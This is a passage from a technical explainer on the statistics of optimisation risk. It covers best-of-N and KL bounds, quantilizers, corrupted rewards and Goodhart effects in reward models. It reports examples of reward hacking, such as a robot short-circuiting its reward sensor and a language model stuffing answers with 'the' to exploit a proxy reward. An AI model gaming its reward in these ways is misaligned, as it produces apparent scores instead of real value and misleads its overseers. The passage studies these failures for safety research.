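Many papers treat the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and one scores higher than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the higher-scoring answer, so the actual divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as more answers are sampled.

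The formula is accurate when the system is unlikely to draw the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. With N = 100, the error is therefore below 0.01 if no output has a probability above one in two million. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two share a score, and the distribution of scores is continuous, with no gaps. When these conditions fail, the formula overstates the divergence, so the bound on p is looser than necessary but still valid.

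### Why an average is weaker than a cap

Best-of-100 multiplies an option's probability by at most 100, because the multiplier, N u^(N−1), is at most N. So if the base rate η is one in 10,000, the chance of a bad pick, p, is at most 1%. If we know only that the divergence is 3.6, p could be as high as 47%.

The difference arises because a system with the same average could pick a bad option 47% of the time and otherwise choose among the good ones as the base distribution would. It would multiply the probability of bad options by nearly 4,700 and that of good ones by 0.53. The logarithms of these factors are about 8.5 and −0.63, and their average, weighted by the system's 47% and 53% probabilities, is 3.6. A huge change confined to a rare group can therefore produce about the same average as the moderate changes that best-of-100 makes across the top of the distribution.

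A lower base rate helps surprisingly little. For small η, the KL bound on p is close to (D + ln 2) / ln(1/η), so it shrinks only with the logarithm of η:

| Base rate η | Cap of 100 on the ratio | KL divergence of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

If one in 10,000 options is bad, then to guarantee that the chance of a bad pick is at most 1%, we would have to limit the KL divergence to 0.036, less than a fifth of the divergence of best-of-2.

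KL divergence is much better at limiting how far the average score can rise. As Mroueh proves, if scores under the base distribution have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, a divergence of D raises the average score by at most √(2D) standard deviations. For D = 3.6 the limit is 2.69, and best-of-100 reaches 2.51. The same number that nearly pins down the gain in score says little about the chance of a rare event. (With heavy-tailed scores, a small divergence may not limit the gain in score either.)

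Between the average and the cap lies a family of measures, the Rényi divergences:

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(a)^α B(a)^(1−α)

The larger α is, the more weight the Rényi divergence gives to the options whose probability has grown most. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows without limit. Mroueh bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-N for every α. For N = 100 and a base rate of one in 10,000, those bounds and the data processing inequality together limit p, the chance of a bad pick, to 47% at α = 1, 7% at α = 2, 1.3% at α = 10 and 1% as α grows without limit.

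These are all worst cases. In the idealised reinforcement learning described earlier, with Gaussian scores and Δ = 0.5, a divergence of 3.6 raises the odds of a bad pick by a factor of only 3.8, which makes p about 0.04%. But a developer can rely on that figure only if they know how the bad options score, which the KL bound does not require.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted a system that pursues a goal without taking the bizarre shortcuts a maximiser might find. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of her work, suggests using the actions a human might take as the base distribution, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything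 the human might conceivably do.

Taylor's guarantee is that, if hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost of a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for a pick from the top 10% and 100 times for a pick from the top 1%. The bound on p is the special case in which every bad option has a cost of 1 and every good option has a cost of 0.

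The proof is the same rescaling argument. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes it out in full, including the case of an option that straddles the edge of the top fraction. Conversely, the guarantee can fail if a rule makes any option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, because all the hidden cost might sit on that option. Anyone who knows nothing about where the costs lie therefore has to cap this ratio at 1/q for every option. A quantilizer maximises the expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows.

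In practice, one can draw n options and pick at random from the best k. This raises an option's probability of being picked to at most n/k times its probability in a single draw. Picking at random from the top 100 of 10,000 draws therefore has the same cap, a factor of 100, as taking the best of 100 draws. For Gaussian scores, the first method gives an average score about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the second, but it requires 100 times as many draws.

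How much safety a quantilizer adds depends on how large a scoring advantage the bad options have. Consider an insurer whose base distribution contains one bad pricing rule in 10,000. If scores are Gaussian and bad rules score half a standard deviation higher on average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has about a 0.03% chance of picking a bad rule, compared with 0.06% for a maximiser that examines 10,000 rules. For this modest improvement, the insurer gives up 1.2 standard deviations of apparent score. If an error in the profit forecast instead makes bad rules outscore everything else, the maximiser picks one 63% of the time and the quantilizer 1% of the time.

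### The base distribution has to be safe already

The bound multiplies the base rate of bad options, η, by 1/q. If 1% of the insurer's rules are bad, picking from the top 1% guarantees nothing, because η/q is 100%. The owner needs η to be much smaller than q, and q to be small enough for the selected options to be worth having.

Diluting the base rate with useless options, as in the earlier example, doesn't get round this. If the insurer adds 990,000 rules that all score below its original 10,000, the bound for q = 1% falls from 100% to 1%. But the top 1% now consists of all the original rules, and the bound has improved only because the quantilizer picks among them at random instead of optimising.

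Human behaviour is an appealing base distribution because people seldom do anything catastrophic, at least with the powers they usually have. But an accurate enough model of a particular person might predict one action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would give it more options, but some of these would come from the model's mistakes and might not be safe.

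A system that only needs a good enough result could still build a maximiser to get it, and a quantilizer might do this if its base distribution includes that option. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if delegating to a maximiser is very unusual in the base distribution. If a human would do it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do it at most once in 10,000. This reply is weaker for a business where people delegate to optimisers every day. An insurer's staff, asked for a better tariff, might well run a program that maximises forecast profit.

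### Repeated decisions

When a system quantilizes each decision separately, the risk accumulates. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and q = 1%, each choice has up to a 1% chance of being bad. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one bad pick could reach 63%, compared with 1% if the system had drawn every option at random.

That calculation assumes that each bad pick does its harm alone. When harm comes from a combination of choices, the factors multiply. Suppose a pricing system makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about which items on a form to use, and the base distribution settles each by a fair coin flip. Every item is harmless alone, but one combination identifies customers' ethnicity almost perfectly. Its base probability is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 50% picks the higher-scoring option in each decision. If the options that make up the harmful combination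 score higher in all 20 decisions, the quantilizer chooses that combination with certainty, although no single decision exceeds its cap of 2.

According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cautious remedy is to treat the whole series of decisions as one option and quantilize once. The original bound then covers the series, including harmful combinations of decisions, but the factor of 1/q applies to the whole series instead of to each decision. For q = 1% and 20 decisions, the geometric average is a factor of about 1.26 per decision.

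Quantilizing the total over many decisions, instead of each decision separately, can greatly reduce performance. With 100 independent decisions whose Gaussian scores add up, quantilizing each at 1% gains about 2.67 standard deviations per decision, while quantilizing the total at 1% gains about 0.27. Someone who can show that the hidden harms of separate decisions add up can safely optimise harder, but the pricing example shows how much depends on that assumption.

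### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximiser?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is no safer than a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits.

Their argument starts from a computer program that lists random draws from the base distribution in a fixed order. About one entry in 1,024 belongs to the top fraction, so one usually appears within the first few thousand entries. Stating its position takes roughly 10 bits, and describing the program takes a constant number more. A maximiser that can send that many bits can therefore match the quantilizer's threshold score. Conversely, there are only 1,024 messages of 10 bits, so if the base distribution favours short messages, the best of them has a probability not far below 1/1,024. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q then scores at least as well. Safety researchers have generally found limiting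 an AI's output to be an unsatisfactory safeguard, and the critics conclude that quantilizers should fare no better.

The argument compares scores, although the guarantee is about harm. The second half of the argument also works only if the base distribution favours short messages. With a distribution of human actions, the best 10-bit message could be one that a human would almost never send. A maximiser would send it every time, while a quantilizer would send it at most 1,024 times as often as the human. Constants that a theorist can ignore also matter here, because 10 extra bits multiply the bound on p by 1,024, enough to turn a guarantee of 0.1% into no guarantee.

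The critics have a point when q is very small and the base distribution is over arbitrary programs, because the top fraction may then consist largely of programs that are themselves powerful optimisers. The formula also reflects this risk, since η is no longer small compared with q.

### Unbounded costs and benefits

Taylor's cost guarantee assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey drops that assumption and models an option's performance as its visible score plus a hidden part, which is known only to average at least −k under the base distribution.

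If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected visible score minus k/q. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation (q = 1) still has a guarantee, because large benefits can offset large harms in the average. Suppose one human action in 1,000 does £1 million of hidden harm and another one in 1,000 does £1 million of hidden good. The average is zero, so k is zero. If the harmful actions score well and the beneficial ones don't, a quantilizer with q = 1% can pick a harmful action 10% of the time, losing £100,000 on average.

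A quantilizer is also the wrong choice when hidden harm has a known maximum but hidden benefits don't. Carey shows that the best guarantee then comes either from plain maximisation, which loses at most that maximum, or from imitation.

These results concern expected performance. The bound p ≤ η/q still holds, because it covers only how often bad picks occur, not how much harm they do or how much other picks might gain. Taylor recommends quantilizers for "limited optimization", and the guarantee is most convincing for modest tasks where enormous hidden benefits are implausible.

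Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. Systems that maximised the flawed scores did badly at all three real tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating all the human demonstrations, picking from the top 1% clearly helped the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball.

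The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. But the quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy high-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the proof. A network that generalises wrongly can make a bad action far more than 1/q times as likely. Data were also scarce, because the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38.

The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

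### When some rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to an agent some of whose rewards may be wrong. It gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so a robot that maximised this reading would stay in the shower.

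Everitt and colleagues prove that, without any restriction on the errors, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst strategy's. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible strategy. If all the readings could be false, the robot has no reason to trust the reading for baking cakes over the one for standing in the shower.

They therefore assume that the observed reward is false in at most a known share η of states, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least a tenth of the states must have a true reward of 0.9 or more, at least a hundredth 0.99 or more, and so on. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

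At least a share 1 − δ of all states clears the threshold, so the chance of ending in a false one is at most η/(1 − δ). This is the quantilizer bound with q = 1 − δ. In the worst case, a false state is worth nothing and an honest one is worth δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − η/(1 − δ)]

A higher threshold raises the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to end in a false one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √η, which limits regret per step to 1 − (1 − √η)². If 0.1% of states are false, the limit is about 0.06. If one state in 10,000 is false, the threshold is 0.99, the agent ends in a false state at most 1% of the time, and regret is at most about 0.02. Everitt and colleagues show that reward-maximising agents can have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions, even if they try to correct for false readings.

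The bound depends heavily on the assumption about high rewards. In a world with one excellent state and many poor ones, a high threshold might admit only the excellent state and the states whose rewards are falsely high.

The chance of a bad pick also depends on what the agent randomises over. In one of their examples, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to the same false state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends in the false state, while one that picks at random between the two states ends there half the time. The false state has a much larger share of the base distribution over actions than of the one over states.

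### How bad a bad pick can be

Bounds on p limit how often the system picks a bad option, not how much damage that option does. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and q = 1%, p is at most 1% whether a bad pricing rule costs the insurer £30 or £30 million. Taylor's guarantee for expected cost accounts for the size of the loss. If every bad rule costs £30 million, a random draw has an expected cost of £3,000, and the quantilizer's choice has an expected cost of at most £300,000. To use this guarantee, the owner must know the average cost under the base distribution, which may depend almost entirely on penalties too rare to appear in any sample.

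The bounds also apply separately to each level of severity. Suppose one bad option in 100 is catastrophic, so the base rate of catastrophic options is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% then picks a catastrophic option at most 0.01% of the time, and a search that keeps the best of 10,000 draws does so at most 1% of the time. But if the catastrophic options have the highest scores, they will make up much more than one in 100 of the bad picks. With a KL divergence of 3.6, the bound on picking a catastrophic option is still 31%, even though such options are this rare.

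## How does this differ from the winner's curse and Goodhart's law?

All three effects come from keeping the option with the highest score, but they concern different quantities. The winner's curse is about how far the chosen option falls short of its estimate. Goodhart's law is about what happens to true value when people optimise a stand-in for it. The unethical optimization principle is about how often the chosen option is bad.

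### The winner's curse

In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield offered an explanation for oil companies' poor returns on offshore leases. Every bidder estimates how much oil is in the ground, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win the auction, so the winner has usually overestimated. The same thing, called the optimiser's curse, happens when one person estimates the value of many options and picks the one that looks best. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the general point that choosing the highest estimate leads to overestimation even if every estimate is unbiased.

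The winner's curse can occur without any bad options. Suppose an insurer compares ten pricing rules that are all lawful and all worth exactly 100, so the chance of a bad pick, p, is zero. Its forecasts are right on average, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten forecasts averages about 115, so if the insurer picks that rule, it expects about 115 and gets 100. With 10,000 such rules, it would expect about 138 and still get 100.

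An optimiser can pick a bad option without any estimation noise. If it ignores penalties, it picks a discriminatory rule that earns slightly more than a lawful one, even when its profit forecasts are exact. In the equation T = A − C + Q, the winner's curse comes from the error Q, while the unethical optimization principle comes from the hidden cost C.

Forecasting error and the hidden cost of bad rules can differ greatly in size. Suppose half the variance of Gaussian scores is forecasting error, 1% of rules are bad, and each bad rule has a hidden cost of half a standard deviation. The best of 10,000 rules scores about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.9 of that is error. The hidden cost of the pick averages only 0.03, because the pick is bad just 6% of the time. But the error is a disappointment rather than a loss, because the rule with the highest forecast is still the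 best bet among the good rules if all forecasts are equally reliable. The hidden cost is a real loss, because a good rule with a slightly lower score would have been worth more.

The remedies differ too. The insurer can correct the overestimate by moving every forecast halfway back to the average. That leaves the ranking unchanged, so the optimiser picks the same rule and p doesn't change. The correction does affect p if bad rules have shorter records and therefore noisier forecasts. The insurer should then move those forecasts further back, which removes the part of their extra spread that is due to noise.

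### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into a model that can be written as

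U = V + X

where U is the proxy (the measure that people optimise), V is the true value and X is the error. Optimising means keeping only options whose U is above some high threshold, and the question is what happens to the average V as the threshold rises.

In the terms used so far, U is the apparent score A, V is the true return T, and X is C − Q, so hidden costs and forecasting errors are both errors in Goodhart's sense. Options in the model have more or less true value, but none are labelled bad.

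The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose half of a language model's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and a scoring system scores each answer as V plus an error independent of V. The table shows the share of right answers among answers scoring above a threshold. The Gaussian error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has rate 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability x⁻³.

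| Proxy score above | Gaussian error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

A wrong answer needs an error one unit larger than a right answer does to reach the same score. With Gaussian errors, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so a score above 10 is strong evidence that the answer is right. With power-law errors, an error above 99 is only 3% more likely than one above 100, so a score above 100 is hardly any evidence that the answer is right.

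*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three outcomes occur whenever true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options approaches its maximum if errors are Gaussian, levels off if they are two-sided exponential, and returns to the average of a random choice if they are heavy-tailed.

### Huge rewards at almost no divergence

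Developers hope that limiting a language model's KL divergence from the original model will keep errors in the learned reward from doing harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy (a way of choosing outputs) reaches the target within the limit.

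Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Those outputs add at least about c to the average reward, because c/t times t is c. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³, and c is 10. With a threshold t of 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, which raises the average reward by 15 at a divergence of 0.15. With t = 1 million, it produces them once in 100,000 attempts. The average reward still rises by 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the reward had an exponential tail of rate 1, raising the average reward by 10 this way would require a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

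The second policy behaves almost exactly like the original model, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed (no heavier than exponential), the gain in true value goes to zero as the policy's divergence from the original model does. When only the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the outputs get no better. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although here it means a lack of improvement over the original model.

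These results don't require the error to be independent of true value. The encouraging counterpart assumes that error and value are independent and light-tailed, and that value has no upper limit. Under those assumptions, weakening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to lead to a large reward at a large divergence. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the reward is high, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can make room for this under the cap by giving up quality elsewhere. This part of their argument is informal.

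Limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence closes the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward, for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones but no power laws. For a power law with ν = 3, Hölder's inequality gives a similar guarantee for any order above 1.5. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so it rises as the KL divergence falls towards zero. Such a limit stops the proxy reward from growing without bound, but it doesn't ensure that true value improves.

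### Selecting only the highest scores

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler procedure, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of these outputs returns to the original model's as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

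For power laws, "sufficiently heavier" means that the ν of the error is smaller than the ν of the true value by more than 1. Suppose the error has a ν of 3 and the true value a ν of 3.5. The chance that an extreme score t comes from true value then falls in proportion to t^(−0.5). But when true value is the cause, it is about as large as t, so the average true value still grows in proportion to t^0.5, even though nearly every pick is a fluke. If the true value has a ν of 5 instead, the chance falls in proportion to t^(−2) and the gain disappears.

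El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result agrees with this once an error is corrected. They conclude that with power laws, proxy and value become negatively correlated among top scorers whenever the error's tail is heavier. But a constant they describe as positive in their formula is positive only if the power laws' indexes differ by more than 1.

In a synthetic test, Kwa and colleagues took the best of up to 65,536 draws, with true value twice as spread out as the error in most cases. With Gaussian error, true value kept rising as the number of draws grew. With lognormal or Student's t error, it rose and then fell in all six cases, with the decline starting at around 100 to 1,000 draws in five of them. With error from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never helped much.

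They also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training adjusted its penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this.

### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

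Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The Pythia rewards looked Gaussian. The Starling rewards had a heavier tail than a Gaussian, and the test could not settle whether it was heavy in the strict sense. (The text of the paper names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the figure shows Starling.)

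Random tokens are gibberish, so they also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's rewards for these were approximately Gaussian. This result is more relevant because a developer would start from a model that writes sensible text.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so a third test searched for high-reward sequences directly, using an optimisation method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward at a divergence of 13.35. Best-of-N would reach the same divergence by choosing from about 1.7 million ordinary samples.

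These tests suggest that rewards are light-tailed in two small reward models, but they don't rule out rare sequences with enormous rewards, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also doesn't imply a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in error and value could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

### Why the two lessons about tails agree

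Beale and colleagues find power-law scores less dangerous than Gaussian ones, while Kwa and colleagues find heavy-tailed error more dangerous than light-tailed error, but the same mathematics underlies both results. In the table of right and wrong answers, the right answers are a group whose scores are higher by 1. Their odds increase without limit for Gaussian errors, increase by a factor of e for exponential errors and do not change for power laws, as the earlier limits for a mean advantage predict.

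When a heavy tail makes a fixed advantage negligible, the owner benefits if bad options had that advantage, but gains nothing from the search if valuable options had it.

The two papers also differ in where the heavy tail is and which outcome they measure. Beale and colleagues compare two groups of scores with the same tail index and ask how often the pick is bad. Suppose the true returns of pricing rules exceed x with probability x⁻³, and forecasts are exact except for the 1% of rules that are bad, which look 20% better than they are. The odds of a bad pick rise by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.73, so p, the chance of a bad pick, is 1.7% in any large search. The best of a million rules has a true return of about 135 on average, compared with 1.5 for a random rule, and even a bad winner's true return is five sixths of its score.

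Kwa and colleagues ask how much value the search gains when the error has a heavier tail than the value. Suppose true returns are now Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the forecasting error exceeds x with probability x⁻³, and bad rules have a fixed hidden cost of 0.5. The rule with the highest forecast out of a million is bad only about 1% of the time, so p is barely different from the base rate. But the search gains almost nothing, because the chosen rule's true return is only about 0.04 standard deviations above average, whereas exact forecasts would have found a rule about 4.9 above.

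A third possibility is that only the hidden costs have a power-law tail. With the other quantities Gaussian and all of them independent, the limits for a large search are:

| What has the power-law tail | Chance of a bad pick | True return of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| True return, in both groups | returns to the base rate | grows without limit |
| Forecasting error, in both groups | returns to the base rate | returns to the average |
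| Hidden cost, in bad options only | tends to 1 | returns to the average |

The table follows from the model and the results above. The apparent scores are fat-tailed in all three rows, so an owner who checks only the shape of their distribution cannot tell the best case from the worst.

### When the error depends on the true value

The encouraging results for light tails assume that error and value are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this seems to be false in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimising a learned reward too hard lowers true quality. That should not happen if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it happens because the two are not independent.

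It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, true value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with lucky errors, so true value stops rising. (They give its limit as 0. Gaussian errors favour the top of the range, so it should be 1, but the point stands.)

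El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options tends to minus infinity.

The rule that heavier tails are worse can reverse when the error depends on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. True value falls towards its minimum of zero, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

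They also find that true value keeps growing when value and error are both Gaussian, whatever the correlation, as long as value varies more than error. That condition matters. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the value and their correlation is −0.75, each extra unit of proxy score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a unit. (This follows from the standard formula for correlated Gaussians.)

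Gui and colleagues reach a similar result without any correlation. If Gaussian errors are most spread out for the worst options, best-of-N can do worse than a random choice. In one simulated failure, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. This is another form of the effect of extra spread, γ, in which a group that is worse on average but more varied wins once the search is large enough.

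*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* estimates where this turn comes. If correct answers have a higher average reward μ but incorrect ones a larger standard deviation σ, the incorrect answers catch up at about

n* = exp[(μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / 2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²]

samples. With a gap of 0.5 between the averages and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the formula gives 23. That is too early. As in the earlier example with the same gap and spreads, the tails cross at a score of 2.5, the typical best of about 100 draws. The error comes from the shortcut √(2 ln n).

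### Knowing which case applies

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system. Developers cannot write down what they truly want, so they cannot measure the tail of the error. Maier and colleagues regard harmful over-optimisation as a plausible default and call for a limit on how hard developers optimise such systems. Their choice of default is a judgement, because the theorems they cite cover only particular distributions.

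Where someone can check the true value, as with mathematics or code, measurement is possible, but the shape of the scores is a poor guide. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on N would improve results, for 65 combinations of task and reward model. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, the spread of the top scores got 0.36. A measure of how good the top-scoring answers really were got 0.98. (Terms can also mislead here. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which deals with bounded rewards, a "heavy tail" means that many answers score close to the maximum.)

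Even with labelled answers, a test shows only what happens in searches of about the same size. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true value always started to fall within 512 draws when the errors were t-distributed with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall. If a reward model is wrong only about the top-scoring one in a million answers, that flaw can change the average result of a best-of-1,000 test by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. But a best-of-a-million search would pick one of those answers 63% of the time.

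## How can the risk be measured and reduced in practice?

An insurer's computer can score thousands of pricing rules in a second, but a lawyer may need an hour to decide whether one is bad. Practical methods therefore have to work with few inspections. The most useful rules to inspect are those with the highest scores, since the optimiser will choose one of them.

### Inspecting the top of the ranking

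*An Unethical Optimization Principle* sets out a procedure for estimating p, the chance of a bad pick:

1. Draw a sample of options and rank them by apparent score.
2. Inspect the k highest-scoring options by hand and label each one good or bad.
3. Take the highest score outside this group as a cutoff, and calculate how far each of the k scores exceeds it.
4. Fit one curve to the excesses of the good options and another to those of the bad options.
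5. Use the two curves to simulate which group produces the highest score.

The curves are generalized Pareto distributions, which approximate the tail of almost any common distribution above a high cutoff. In this family, the share of excesses larger than x is

(1 + ξx/τ)^(−1/ξ)

where ξ is the tail index and τ (tau) sets how far the scores extend beyond the cutoff. Each group has its own τ, but both share one ξ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

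Each round of the simulation picks a random number of bad options, close to the number the inspectors found, then draws that many scores from the bad curve and keeps the best one. It then calculates the chance that no good option beats this score. The estimate of p is the average of these chances over many rounds.

The curves are needed because the share of bad options in the top k can be far below p. Suppose 10,000 options have Gaussian scores and 10% of the options are bad, with the same mean score as the good ones but 20% more spread (Δ = 0, γ = 0.2). The top 200 then contain about 40 bad options, or 20%. These exceed the cutoff by 0.48 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.36 for the good ones, so bad options make up a larger share of the top ten than of the top 200, and one comes first 54% of the time.

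Beale and colleagues tested the procedure on the same simulated searches described earlier, with k = 200. The table shows averages over 10,000 samples:

| Scores | Advantage of bad options | True p | Bad share of top 200 | Fitted estimate of p | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none | 10.2% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian | Δ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 25.7% | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| Gaussian | γ = 0.2 | 54.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 46.4% |
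| Gaussian | both | 86.8% | 38.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| t, ν = 12 | none | 9.8% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 5.2% |
| t, ν = 12 | Δ = 0.5 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 25.4% | 5.4% |
| t, ν = 12 | γ = 0.2 | 33.7% | 18.3% | 37.6% | 20.1% |
| t, ν = 12 | both | 50.1% | 32.1% | 58.4% | 33.0% |
| t, ν = 4 | none | 9.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| t, ν = 4 | Δ = 0.5 | 11.8% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| t, ν = 4 | γ = 0.2 | 17.9% | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.8% |
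| t, ν = 4 | both | 20.7% | 22.8% | 24.3% | 5.1% |

For Gaussian scores with any advantage, the fitted estimate is much better than the raw share, though it is too high in all twelve rows, by 2 to 8 percentage points. An overestimate is the safer error, but an auditor has one sample, not 10,000, and Beale and colleagues report that single estimates can be "highly variable". Inspecting 500 options instead of 200 makes the estimates less variable.

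Power is how often a statistical test detected a difference between the two values of τ. The test reports a difference about 5% of the time even when the groups are identical, so a power near 5% means it isn't detecting any real difference.

More inspections would hardly help when scores follow a power law. If ν is 4, one in 16 of the scores above any high cutoff is more than twice the cutoff, for good and bad options alike, even if the bad scores are 20% more spread out. The extra spread puts more bad options above the cutoff but doesn't change how far they exceed it. Beale and colleagues expect the bad group to have the larger τ whenever it has an advantage, which is not true of an exact power law. But under a power law the mix of good and bad options is nearly constant throughout the far tail, so the raw share is a fair estimate of p. In the t₄ row for γ = 0.2, the raw share is 15.7% and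 the true p is 17.9%.

The estimate applies to a random search as large as the sample. To extend it to a search ten times as large, an auditor could multiply the numbers of good and bad options above the cutoff by ten and repeat the simulation, but the result would depend on extending the curves far beyond the scores used to fit them. A random sample also would not contain the variants that a search builds from its own best results.

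Inspecting the top of the ranking is worthwhile even without an estimate. Suppose scores are Gaussian, the base rate is 1%, and bad options have both advantages. Among 200 rules picked at random from 10,000, a lawyer would find about two bad ones. Among the top 200 there are nine or ten, and they are the ones an optimiser is most likely to adopt. Beale and colleagues consider these examples perhaps more important than the estimate, because they show where problems arise and how to change the search. (After such a change, the old estimate no longer applies.)

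### Working back to the base rate

The bad share of the top k, written p̂, should also contain information about the base rate η. Beale and colleagues reverse the formula that links η to p and get

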